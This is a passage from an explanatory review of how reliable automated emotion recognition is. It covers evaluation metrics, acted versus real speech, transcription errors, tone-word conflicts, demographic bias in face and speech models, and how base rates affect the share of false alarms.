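| Anger | 3 | 0 |

accuracy = 40 / 65 = 61.5%

A program that always answered "neutral" would get 38 right, or 58.5%. SenseVoice was right on two more utterances than that.

The 24% figure gives each utterance a weight that is inversely proportional to how common its emotion is. An angry utterance counts 3.61 and a neutral one 0.285, so each of the six emotions contributes the same total. The result equals the average recall:

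weighted accuracy = (97.4% + 50% + 0% + 0% + 0% + 0%) / 6 = 24.6%

A system that always answers "neutral" scores 16.7% on this measure. Yeung and colleagues use "unweighted accuracy" to mean plain accuracy, but most speech papers use it to mean average recall, so readers can easily confuse the two when comparing the figures with other work.

They calculated another weighted score of 92.5% from the same predictions. That formula treats each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and counts correct "no" answers. SenseVoice never detected anger, but it scored 62 / 65 = 95.4% for anger because 62 of the 65 people weren't angry. A vendor could quote 92.5% for software that missed every sad, frightened, surprised and angry speaker.

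Yeung and colleagues quote published scores for SenseVoice on IEMOCAP of 65.7% accuracy and 67.9% macro F1, which allow a rough comparison with acted speech. In the clinic, its accuracy was only four points lower, but its macro F1 could not have exceeded 28%, even if every alarm it raised was correct. Accuracy fell so little because the clinic had so many neutral utterances for the model to get right.

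The evidence is thin. Only 27 utterances were not neutral, and the 95% confidence interval for SenseVoice's accuracy runs from 49% to 73%. SenseVoice and FunASR gave identical answers on all 65 utterances, so the study in effect tested two systems. The annotators barely agreed on fear and surprise, with kappas of 0.08 and 0.01, so some of the cases the systems missed may have unreliable labels. The clinician wore the microphone, and the hospital made the recordings for educational videos on social media, which may have led people to hold back. Mandarin adds a difficulty because its speakers use pitch to distinguish words as well as to express emotion.

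*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) reports that, in all six comparisons, models scored lower on a set of over 2,000 patient calls to an automated agent than on acted speech. About eight points of the gap remained after matching for turn length.

### New speakers and new datasets

Some published scores on acted speech overstate how well a system would recognize emotion even in another actor's voice. In small acted datasets each actor performs every emotion, and many researchers split the clips at random, so the same voices appear in training and testing. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, retrained seven published models with random splits and again with the test speakers held out. Accuracy was lower with the speakers held out in all 21 comparisons on three acted datasets, by 6.9 to 63.1 points.

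EmoFormer, a network trained from scratch, dropped from 89.1% to 29.6% on SAVEE when it was tested on speakers left out of its training data. A large fall is unsurprising on SAVEE, which has only four speakers, but the same design also dropped from 80.4% to 49.6% on EARS, which has 107. The model built on wav2vec2, which is pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, held up best. It went from 96.8% to 89.9% on the German dataset EMO-DB and from 84.7% to 70.8% on RAVDESS, but from 84.4% to 58.8% on SAVEE. The usual IEMOCAP scores already come from unseen speakers, because researchers hold out a whole session with its two actors.

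Training on one dataset and testing on another is a harsher check, because the recording conditions and labellers change along with the speakers. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on IEMOCAP, and its macro F1 was 82.4% on held-out IEMOCAP speakers, 31.5% on MSP-Podcast and 24.7% on MELD.

The comparison overstates the accuracy lost in transfer, because the model was trained on a version of IEMOCAP with four emotions, while MSP-Podcast has eight and MELD seven. The tests therefore included emotions that were absent from its training data. MELD is also a harder test, since even a Qwen2-Audio trained on MELD's own clips reached at most about 40%. So perhaps one-quarter of the 58-point drop from IEMOCAP to MELD is a failure to transfer, and the rest is due to the harder test.

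A system designed to transfer well does little better. *SETEAB* (2026) reports results for all 12 ways of training on one of IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE and testing on another. The new model had the best average accuracy of the four compared, at 37.5%. A company that buys a recogniser trained on someone else's recordings faces much the same problem, but it seldom has labelled calls to measure the loss.

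### What researchers say the systems are for

*Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) compared the uses researchers give for their work with the data they test it on. It reviewed the 88 papers on speech emotion recognition in a random sample drawn from 959 papers in the main speech, language and machine learning venues. About 42% of the 88 cited the goal of making machines, such as voice assistants, respond better to people. Others cited healthcare, emergency or customer service calls, education and entertainment.

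IEMOCAP appeared in 41% of the papers, regardless of their stated use. Of the six most popular datasets, four consist of acted speech and none records people talking to a machine for the purpose of improving it. Wong and colleagues cite research showing that people express emotion more subtly to chatbots than to each other, so these datasets are a particular problem for companion robots. Of the 16 papers that named healthcare as a motive, 11 tested almost entirely on acted speech.

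The emotions studied were just as weakly related to the intended uses. Anger, neutral, sadness and happiness each appeared in at least 65% of the papers, but frustration appeared in only 3.4%. IEMOCAP has a label for frustration, but most researchers who use the dataset omit that label, even though frustration is probably the emotion a call centre would most like to detect.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have a good reason to share a few datasets, because they can compare methods only if they test on the same material. An acted benchmark can show which of two designs is better, but not whether the better one is good enough for a clinic, a setting many of these papers mention in their introductions. The sample covers papers up to 2024, so it misses any shift towards natural speech that the Interspeech challenge may have caused.

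### Do larger audio models close the gap?

Developers might reply that only small models fail this way, and that networks pretrained on enormous amounts of ordinary speech will not depend on actors. Some evidence supports this. The wav2vec2 model lost the least accuracy when Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested on speakers left out of training, and all the leading challenge entries rely on large pretrained networks.

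Larger models have not removed the difference between acted and natural speech. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio, which has about seven billion parameters, separately on each dataset. Its average macro F1 was 66.0% on the 28 acted datasets and 40.1% on the other seven, although two of those seven are television dramas or comedies, which also use actors. The model stayed below 40% on MSP-Podcast despite that dataset's 213,000 clips.

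Larger models don't always do better on natural speech either. *Audio System One Model* (2026) describes a small classifier that reached an F1 of 38.3% on MSP-Podcast. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best general audio model tested without extra training, scored 31.1%. A related model with three billion parameters scored 35.7% after training on 169,000 clips. The probabilities from the models without extra training were worse than giving every clip the same probabilities, based on how common each emotion is.

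Commercial models have also had low accuracy on natural speech. *EmoS* (2026) reports accuracies of 36.0% for GPT-4o-Audio and 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on real speech from YouTube. The EmoS model, trained on synthetic speech, reached 62.9% on the YouTube speech, compared with 83.8% on a synthetic test. Both commercial models are now old. In an example from Dutta's thesis, the newer Gemini 3 labelled a clip "happy" although all six human annotators had heard fear. A single clip is little evidence of how often such errors happen.

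None of these experiments includes the strongest current models, which might do considerably better. The balanced MSP-Podcast test, whose labels are private, would be a good way to evaluate them.

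## What happens when the transcript is wrong, the face is hidden or the signals conflict?

Most benchmarks supply a correct transcript, and most of their clips show a face and contain words that match the speaker's tone. In ordinary use, a speech recogniser can drop a word, a person can turn away from the camera, and an angry customer can speak politely. Better engineering can correct many transcript errors and help a system choose which signal to trust, but it can't recover an expression the camera never recorded or anger the speaker hides from everyone.

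### Wrong words

If a customer says "I'm not happy with this" and the speech recogniser drops "not", the text encoder produces the vector for a satisfied customer, which the system then combines with the voice features. Trained systems tend to rely on the words, so the voice may not correct the mistake. If the system also uses dialogue history, the wrong sentence becomes part of the context for later turns.

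Engineers measure such mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If the transcript drops "not" from the customer's five-word sentence, the error rate is 20%. Dropping "with" gives the same rate but leaves the emotion intact. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular error will affect the label.

Most published scores don't account for transcription errors. Using the supplied reference transcripts lets researchers compare emotion models without also comparing speech recognisers, and a team that switched to automatic transcripts on its own would look worse than its rivals. *From Generative to Discriminative* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) lists six earlier MELD systems that use text, including DialogueMMT, and all six use the reference transcripts.

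The team, from the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland and the company Uniphore, tested one system with both kinds of transcript. It combines a speech encoder with a language model of three billion parameters. Whisper's word error rate was 8.1% on IEMOCAP and 32.4% on MELD. The team also compared two ways of getting an answer: letting the language model write the label, or adding a small classification layer that scores each emotion directly. These are the macro F1 scores on MELD:

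| Input | Model writes the label | Classification layer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Speech + automatic transcript | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| Speech + automatic transcript + previous utterance | 37.8% | 36.5% |
| Speech + reference transcript | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Speech + reference transcript + previous utterance | 47.0% | 48.8% |

When the model generates the label, adding a perfect transcript to the speech raises the score by 13.9 points, while adding an automatic transcript raises it by 5.7. Including the previous utterance adds another point with perfect transcripts but nothing with automatic ones.

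The choice of transcript also affects which method looks better. In four of the six configurations that use text, the method that wins with perfect transcripts loses with automatic ones, but most of the margins are small. The classification layer's 37.1% trails by 0.6 points, and its scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.1. An improvement measured on perfect transcripts can therefore disappear in use, but these results are weak evidence that the ranking reverses.

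Tests on MELD also exaggerate how much speech recognition errors reduce accuracy. Software cut the dataset's clips from the episodes using subtitle times, and many are so short that Whisper found no words in them, even though the reference transcript contains a whole line. A system given the reference transcript therefore gets words that aren't in the recording. When Watawana and colleagues kept only utterances with a transcription error rate below 100%, the accuracy of the classification layer with automatic transcripts and context rose from 54.5% to 57.5%. The same system reached 66.0% with reference transcripts on the full test set.

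On IEMOCAP, which has clear studio sound, adding an automatic transcript raised the score for speech alone by 4.8 points, and adding a perfect transcript raised it by 6.3. Neither dataset consists of telephone calls, so a call centre would have to measure for itself how much transcription errors lower the score.

Transcription errors may also be most common in emotional speech, where they do the most harm. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that even laboratory recordings of emotional speech can produce high word error rates, which researchers generally attribute to the way emotion distorts the voice.

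Some of these errors can be fixed. *Revise, Reason, and Recognize* (2024) gives a language model several candidate transcripts from the recogniser and asks it to correct the errors, explain the emotional cues and then name the emotion. This could restore a missing "not" if another candidate contains it, but not a sentence that the microphone missed.

### Hidden faces and missing sound

If software detects that no face is visible, it can leave the video out. Otherwise, the face encoder turns a hand or a blurred patch into a vector as if it were a face, and the system combines that vector with its other inputs as evidence of emotion. The effect on performance depends on what those other inputs are. CLEAR's performance dropped little without face frames because it still had the words, the sound and the earlier turns.

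*Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIME, a benchmark of 2,000 video clips covering seven emotions. It tests models under seven conditions, from intact clips to clips with neither facial detail nor sound. The best of seven models, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an overall F1 of 46.6%. The table shows the weighted F1 of four models in each condition.

| Removed from the clips | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Doubao Seed 2.0 | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5-nano |
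|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.8% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 19.9% |
| Facial detail | 49.8% | 48.3% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| Facial structure (more severe) | 50.1% | 45.6% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Whole picture | 42.8% | 39.2% | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| Sound | 51.3% | 45.7% | 40.6% | 18.0% |
| Facial detail and sound | 37.3% | 38.0% | 30.8% | 16.6% |
| Facial structure and sound | 47.3% | 47.7% | 44.4% | 33.5% |

When facial detail was already missing, Gemini scored 12.5 points lower without sound than with it, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 16.1 points lower. Jia and colleagues conclude that sound compensates for an unreliable face. But other results don't make sense as effects of the damage. Gemini scored higher without sound than on intact clips. With facial structure missing, six of the seven models scored higher without sound than with it.

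The likely reason is that each condition uses different clips. The published percentages are consistent with groups of about 160 to 400 clips, roughly 2,000 in total, so some groups may be harder than others. MIME shows that these models are poor at reading emotion from incomplete video, but it can't reliably measure how much each kind of damage affects them. Testing the models on the same clips in all seven conditions would do that.

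The scores may also be low because the test includes none of the largest models. Three of the seven models tested are OpenAI's "nano" or "mini" versions, and Gemini's is the lighter Flash version. But many of the clips come from film and television datasets, where expressions are clearer than in a kitchen or a shop, so a less theatrical test might be harder.

All seven models described the remaining cues better than they interpreted them. Gemini averaged 6.5 out of 10 for describing the face, body, scene and sound, and 5.2 for inferring the emotion. Qwen3.5-plus graded the models' reasoning, including its own, and gave itself the highest score by a narrow margin, but its grades agreed closely with those of three human experts on a sample.

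Developers can train a system on deliberately damaged inputs, or add a check that excludes unusable images of a face. A robot could also wait until the person turns round. These measures stop bad evidence from misleading the system, but they don't recover the expression it missed.

### Words that contradict the voice

In sarcasm, the words and the voice often conflict. Someone who resents a colleague's success may say "Congratulations on your promotion!" in a flat voice, and a system that relies on the words will report happiness. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, made 378 synthetic clips with this kind of conflict, in Chinese and English, and had 12 people check that the voice conveyed the intended emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni was 75.4% accurate on RAVDESS, where actors speak neutrally worded sentences, and 34.7% accurate on the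 conflicting clips.

Words can also outweigh the voice in a model's judgement when the speaker isn't being sarcastic. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), the audio model Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including a whisper and a laugh. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) found in *MuSaG* that people relied heavily on sound to detect sarcasm in German television clips, while the nine models tested did best with text.

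An angry customer who stays polite is harder to detect than a sarcastic one, because the words are neutral and the voice is only slightly strained. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) reproduced this situation with 353 spoken requests. They wrote each request in neutral and frustrated words, and had a speech synthesiser read both versions in a calm and a frustrated voice. They then asked eight audio models to ignore the words and label the voice.

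| Words | Voice | Clips that the models labelled frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Frustrated | 0% to 3.1% |
| Frustrated | Calm | 40% to 75% |

Ten listeners judged the neutral-word clips correctly 65.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. All eight models performed at chance on the same clips. Seven of the eight detected strong acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips, so their difficulty is with milder frustration.

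The two open models lost some of the information about frustration in the voice before they answered. A simple classifier reading the middle of the audio encoder could tell which of two clips had the frustrated voice 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. At the point where the models produce their answer, accuracy fell to 61% and 54%. This loss suggests that better training could help, though the synthetic voices may differ from those of real customers.

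On real calls, too, a transcript can miss a patient's frustration. *Does the Voice Matter?* found that about 59% of patients' turns on calls with an automated clinical agent had only one or two words, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP. One patient answered "Some of the time" in a frustrated voice, and another gave the same answer without frustration. Across 30 calls, annotators marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five language models working from transcripts each found only three or four of them.

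Giving the models the sound helped only in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 of the 39 when told to attend to the patient's delivery, but it also raised 77 false alarms, so fewer than one in four of its alarms was right. With a general instruction, it found four. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash also found four, even when told to attend to delivery. Telephone sound quality probably did not cause the poor results, because passing acted speech through a simulated telephone line barely changed the accuracy of the two models tested.

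Ordinary mismatches between words and voice reduce accuracy less than these hard cases do. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) estimates valence, arousal and dominance separately from the words and the voice, and scores conflict by the distance between the two sets of estimates. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, a rise of one standard deviation in this score increased the odds of an error by 15% on MELD, 20% on CMU-MOSEI and 25% on a set of acted recordings. On MELD, where the model was wrong 42% of the time with a minimal prompt, that would raise the error rate to about 45%. Results for two other models on MELD and CMU-MOSEI were too uncertain to show an effect.

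### Choosing which signal to trust

Video can also be the signal that a system neglects. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMM*, took 2,000 Chinese and 2,000 English clips in which people had labelled the words, sound and picture separately as well as together. The labels are five grades of sentiment, from negative to positive, and not emotions. The team measured each modality's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much accuracy improves when the modality joins each possible combination of the others:

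video's contribution = 1/3 × (gain over no input) + 1/6 × (gain over text) + 1/6 × (gain over audio) + 1/3 × (gain over text and audio)

Video supplied 33.3% of the total when the three signals agreed and 20.8% when they conflicted. Sun and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the large number of video tokens, the units into which a model divides its input. Many of these tokens cover walls and furniture, which leaves little of the model's attention for each useful detail of the face. Adding video to the text and sound had worsened results on conflicting clips, but it improved them once the team masked everything outside the person.

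Neglecting the picture may be partly sensible. In the English clips, the overall label agreed less with the label for the picture (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with the label for the words (0.80). If the picture is often the misleading signal, a good system should give it less weight.

The team's remedy, CHASE, adds a small network to an existing model. This network estimates whether the signals conflict and which ones are reliable, then shifts the model's attention towards the reliable signals and the most informative parts of the picture. The original model needs no retraining.

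| Accuracy on EmoMM | All clips | Conflicting signals | One signal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.5% | 46.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni with CHASE | 50.0% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| VITA-1.5 | 44.5% | 47.8% | 42.8% |
| VITA-1.5 with CHASE | 49.6% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, unaided | 56.4% | 56.2% | 56.1% |

CHASE raises scores by about five or six points, but a stronger model without it scores higher. On clips whose signals agreed, it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's macro F1 from 44.3% to 39.6%. Developers can apply it only to models whose internal calculations they can change, which excludes most commercial ones.

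Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their system, which processes the sound and the words separately before combining them, was 59.4% accurate on the conflicting clips, against 47.3% for the next best system. The 59.4% is probably inflated, because the team chose some settings by their results on those clips. On two collections of acted speech without deliberate conflicts, the system scored 51.1% and 68.1%, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored 70.6% and 87.9%. A company would need to know how often its customers' words and voices conflict to tell which system would make fewer mistakes.

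No choice of weights can remove every error. The listeners in the frustration experiment were wrong in about a third of their judgments, even though they were listening for tone. If a customer's words and voice both stay calm, the software has no evidence of anger to weigh.

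## Whose emotions are misread more often?

Several systems label Black faces and African American English as angry too often, and face-reading models are much less accurate on older adults than on young ones. The evidence on gender, language and accent is less consistent.

### Equal accuracy, unequal false alarms

Suppose a call centre's software classifies each caller as angry or not angry. It handles 1,000 callers from each of two groups, and 100 callers in each group are angry.

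| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry callers flagged | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other callers flagged | 20 of 900 | 80 of 900 |
| Errors | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the emotion whom the system flags anyway. Accuracy is 90% for both groups, but callers who aren't angry are four times as likely to be flagged in Group B as in Group A. Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed anger from false alarms, so a company that compared only accuracy would find no difference between the groups.

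Two text models also wrongly detected anger more often in real tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, and 12 people labelled 875 of them, about half of which had many features of the dialect. Among tweets that the labellers did not consider angry, the widely used model SpanEmo detected anger in 25% of those with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in tweets with many dialect features as in those with few, and missed joy four times as often.

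Averages over all the emotions do not show the extra false alarms for anger on tweets with many dialect features. SpanEmo's average precision was 33% on the whole sample and 35% on those tweets, and its average recall was 82% and 79%, respectively. Fewer false alarms for joy partly offset the extra ones for anger.

Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, a low threshold that probably inflates both of its false-alarm rates. For tweets with many dialect features, they used only the labels from the three labellers who spoke the dialect. Those three generally found more emotion in the tweets than the other labellers did, which should have reduced false alarms, so the labelling rule probably doesn't explain the gap.

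Language models can also apply stereotypes when given only a description of a person. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 on emotion recognition with personas that varied in race, religion, income and other traits. With physically disabled personas, the model mislabelled 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. With Hindu personas, it often labelled negative emotions as guilt. Because the personas are invented, these results show the model's assumptions but not its error rate with real disabled or Hindu people.

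### Race in face reading

The best-known evidence on faces is an older study, Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018). It tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on official photographs of professional basketball players. The sample was 400 players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than White players who smiled equally broadly. For example, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward had almost identical smile scores, but Face++ rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% (The Next Web, 2019). Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

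Newer models have a similar problem. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested one model trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB, two large collections of internet photographs. They ran the models on FairFace, a set of faces that observers had labelled by race, and examined a sample of 2,650 results. Among the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, the table shows the share that were actually smiling or neutral.

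| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

Most of the negative labels were wrong for every group, but the share was much higher for Black, Asian and Indian faces. These are shares of negative labels, not false-alarm rates, so a group with proportionally fewer truly negative faces in FairFace would have a larger share wrong even if the models treated every group alike. The study doesn't report how common negative expressions were in each group, so the photographs may account for some of the difference.

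General-purpose models did better in one test. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 posed photographs of 43 actors, and found no significant difference in accuracy by the actors' sex or race. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because posed expressions are clear, and Rhue found that the disparity in Microsoft's scores appeared only when expressions were ambiguous. The test also compared accuracy, and groups can have equal accuracy but different rates of false alarms.

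### Gender, language and accent in speech

In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five speech models zero-shot on lines from MELD in English, German and Japanese. With audio alone, four of the models differed in accuracy between men and women by 3.6 to 5.2 points, and in recall for individual emotions by more than nine points on average. Part of the recall gap may be due to chance, because rare emotions have few test lines. The fifth model, Ultravox, had the smallest gender gap but also the lowest weighted F1, 27.4%, so its small gap may only reflect poor performance for both men and women.

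Pang and colleagues report the size of each gap but not whether men or women fared worse, and the direction may vary. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) examined models transferred from one speech dataset to another. For one method designed to be fair, the score for anger was 69.9% for men and 60.1% for women in one result, and 48.2% for men and 64.1% for women in another.

Differences between languages also depend on the model. On sound alone, Kimi-Audio's weighted F1 was 57.9% in English and 23.9% in Japanese, while Voxtral, another open model, scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. The German and Japanese versions kept the emotion labels of the English lines, so if a Japanese voice expresses a line differently, a model that reads it correctly may be marked wrong.

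Accent probably affects emotion labels through errors in the transcript, since the words are usually the most informative input. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that the word error rate of Whisper's large-v3 model was 3.6% for Canadian speakers, 7.5% for Americans, 13.0% for speakers with African accents and 19.0% for those with Indian accents. A newer Qwen3 recogniser made fewer errors than Whisper for both White speakers (2.8% against 9.4%) and Black speakers (8.5% against 10.2%), but its error rate was three times as high for Black speakers as for White speakers. Tests that count emotion errors by accent are hard to find, so it is unclear how much these gaps affect the emotion labels.

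### The people companion robots are sold to

The most detailed measurements concern older adults. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five open face models on 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults, each posing six expressions. Every model was 11.7 to 15.2 points less accurate for people aged 69 to 80 than for those aged 19 to 31. People who judged the same photographs were also less accurate on the older faces, but by only 8.6 points.

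The table shows how recognition of each expression changed from young to older faces, in percentage points.

| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

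The AffectNet models are the more accurate pair overall, but they labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. A home robot would see neutral faces most often. The RAF-DB models instead missed fear, disgust and anger. They were also more overconfident on older faces, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.18 to 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for young faces.

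Age may affect automated emotion recognition less for voices than for faces, but the evidence is slight. In *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) asked 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 to express emotions deliberately in Danish and English. They found no significant difference by age or language, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

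Children under 16 make up only about 0.3% of the faces in four widely used collections, according to an automatic age estimate in *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025). Wang cites an experiment by Park and colleagues in which training separately on children's and adults' faces improved accuracy by 22%, which suggests that a model built for adults reads children's faces poorly. Talking toys depend more on speech, and research cited in *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that speech recognisers make more errors with the voices of children and elderly people than with those of other adults.

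Researchers often study the faces of people with dementia to detect the disease, and Wang cites several such studies. If dementia changes expressions enough to help with a diagnosis, a recogniser trained on healthy adults may well misread them, but accuracy at detecting dementia doesn't measure how often that happens.

Parkinson's disease can make people's feelings harder to read from their faces. It reduces facial movement, a sign called hypomimia, in up to 92% of patients, according to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*. *Motor symptoms of Parkinson’s disease* reports that patients smile more slowly and with less movement, and often struggle to produce an expression that matches what they feel. Emotion recognition software may therefore classify a happy patient as neutral. In people with a particular sleep disorder, the change can appear up to ten years before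 diagnosis, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, so a companion robot's owner and maker may not know why the owner's face has become harder to read. Software can distinguish people with Parkinson's from healthy people by their faces, with 78% to 88% accuracy in the studies described in *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*, but tests of how often emotion recognisers misread these patients are hard to find.

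Autistic people also express emotion differently on average. *Facial Expression Production in Autism*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham, found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and more briefly than others, though not less intensely. A system that samples a few frames would probably miss more of these expressions. Measuring the resulting error would require tests with autistic users, preferably checked against their own accounts of what they felt, because observers who aren't autistic may misread the same faces.

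### Where the differences come from

Some groups barely appear in the training data. In the four collections that Hosseini and colleagues examined, about 59% of the faces were White and 1% belonged to people over 54. Khan and Stinson found the darkest skin tones in only 4% of the images they sampled. Uneven labels can also bias a model. In Hosseini and colleagues' count, women were 38% of all faces and 48% of happy ones but only 17% of angry ones, so a model could learn to treat a woman's face as evidence against anger. A better model may not solve this, because ViT and CLIP, two of the newer designs in their comparison, had the highest bias scores despite good accuracy.

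Labellers are a second source of error. In the tweet study, the three labellers who spoke the dialect agreed with each other about anger (kappa 0.71) more than the other labellers did (0.50). The best models generally agreed more with the labellers who didn't speak it. Profanity, which can be friendly in the dialect, affected the labels given by the models and the non-speakers more than those given by the speakers. Models learn such misreadings in training, along with labellers' other habits.

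Real differences in expression matter too. Wang trained a simple classifier on the positions of 68 points on the face, with no information about skin or wrinkles. Its accuracy was 8.3 percentage points lower for older people, even when it had been trained on older people. Human raters of every age showed a similar drop for older faces, so the raters' own age doesn't explain their difficulty. But the models' largest failures go well beyond the difficulty raters had. The AffectNet models mislabelled 56% of the neutral older faces that at least 90% of raters recognised.

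### What correction achieved, and what it cost

Training on more varied text has helped a little. Latimer, a version of GPT trained further on folk tales, oral histories and community publications, falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in African American English as in General American English, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. But its average F1 across the emotions was 56%, lower than GPT-4o-mini's 59%.

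A developer can also penalise a model during training for treating groups differently. Pang and colleagues added a penalty for the largest gap between men and women in any language, first with a fixed strength and then with one that adjusted during training. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio on sound alone. The gender gap is an average of four measures.

| Training | Weighted F1 | Gender gap |
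|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| Strongest fixed penalty | 29.7% | 2.5 points |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 51.4% | 4.3 points |

The strong penalty halved the gap, largely by making the model worse for everybody. The self-adjusting version avoided this but narrowed the gap only a little. When the model also received transcripts, the gap was slightly larger with the self-adjusting penalty than with no penalty (3.5 points against 3.4).

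Both methods above require some information about the groups concerned. Tsai and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the clips easiest for a half-trained model to classify are the ones that fit its stereotypes. They use software to convert these clips into the voices of speakers whose emotions are harder for the model to recognize, keeping the emotion the same, and train the final model on both versions. On CREMA-D, this gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness across gender, race and age than six alternatives. The team had deliberately skewed the training data to about 20 clips of one gender for each clip of the other, so the gain on ordinary data may be smaller.

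Wang got the largest improvement by retraining only the last layer of each face model, the part that turns facial features into an emotion. Training that layer on 36 older people instead of 36 young ones raised accuracy on other older people by 6.1 to 13.7 percentage points. The published figures imply that the three RAF-DB models then lost at least three points on young faces. Training on 18 older and 18 young people kept 76% to 94% of the gain for older people. These results come from one set of posed photographs, but they suggest that a maker of elder-care robots could correct much of the problem with a small sample of its intended users, and that a robot for a whole family would need a sample of mixed ages.

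## When is a prediction reliable enough to act on?

A detector that finds most angry callers and rarely flags anyone else can still raise more false alarms than true ones if few callers are angry. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common anger is among callers, which is rarely the same as in a test set.

### From a score to a count of errors

Suppose a call centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 5% are angry. Its software finds 80% of the angry calls and wrongly flags 10% of the calls that aren't angry.

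true alarms = 80% of 500 = 400

false alarms = 10% of 9,500 = 950

share of alarms that are right = 400 / (400 + 950) = 29.6%

Seven in ten of the software's alarms are false, and it also misses 100 angry calls. Its accuracy is 89.5%, but a program that never flagged a call would score 95%, because only 5% of calls are angry.

The table applies the same detector to 10,000 calls with other shares of anger.

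| Angry calls | True alarms | False alarms | Missed angry calls | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 288 | 964 | 72 | 23% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 100 | 30% |
| 12.5% | 1,000 | 875 | 250 | 53% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 89% |

Anger makes up 12.5% of the balanced MSP-Podcast test and 3.6% of the test that its makers drew without searching for emotional speech. The lower rate of anger alone would cut the share of anger alarms that are correct from 53% to 23%.

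A shortcut gives the same results:

odds that an alarm is right = odds that a call is angry × (recall / false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of angry calls and 10% of other calls. It is eight times as likely to flag an angry call as any other, so most of its alarms are correct only if more than one call in nine is angry. When an emotion is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms more than finding the remaining cases does. If 5% of calls are angry, catching every angry call would raise that share from 30% to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 46%.

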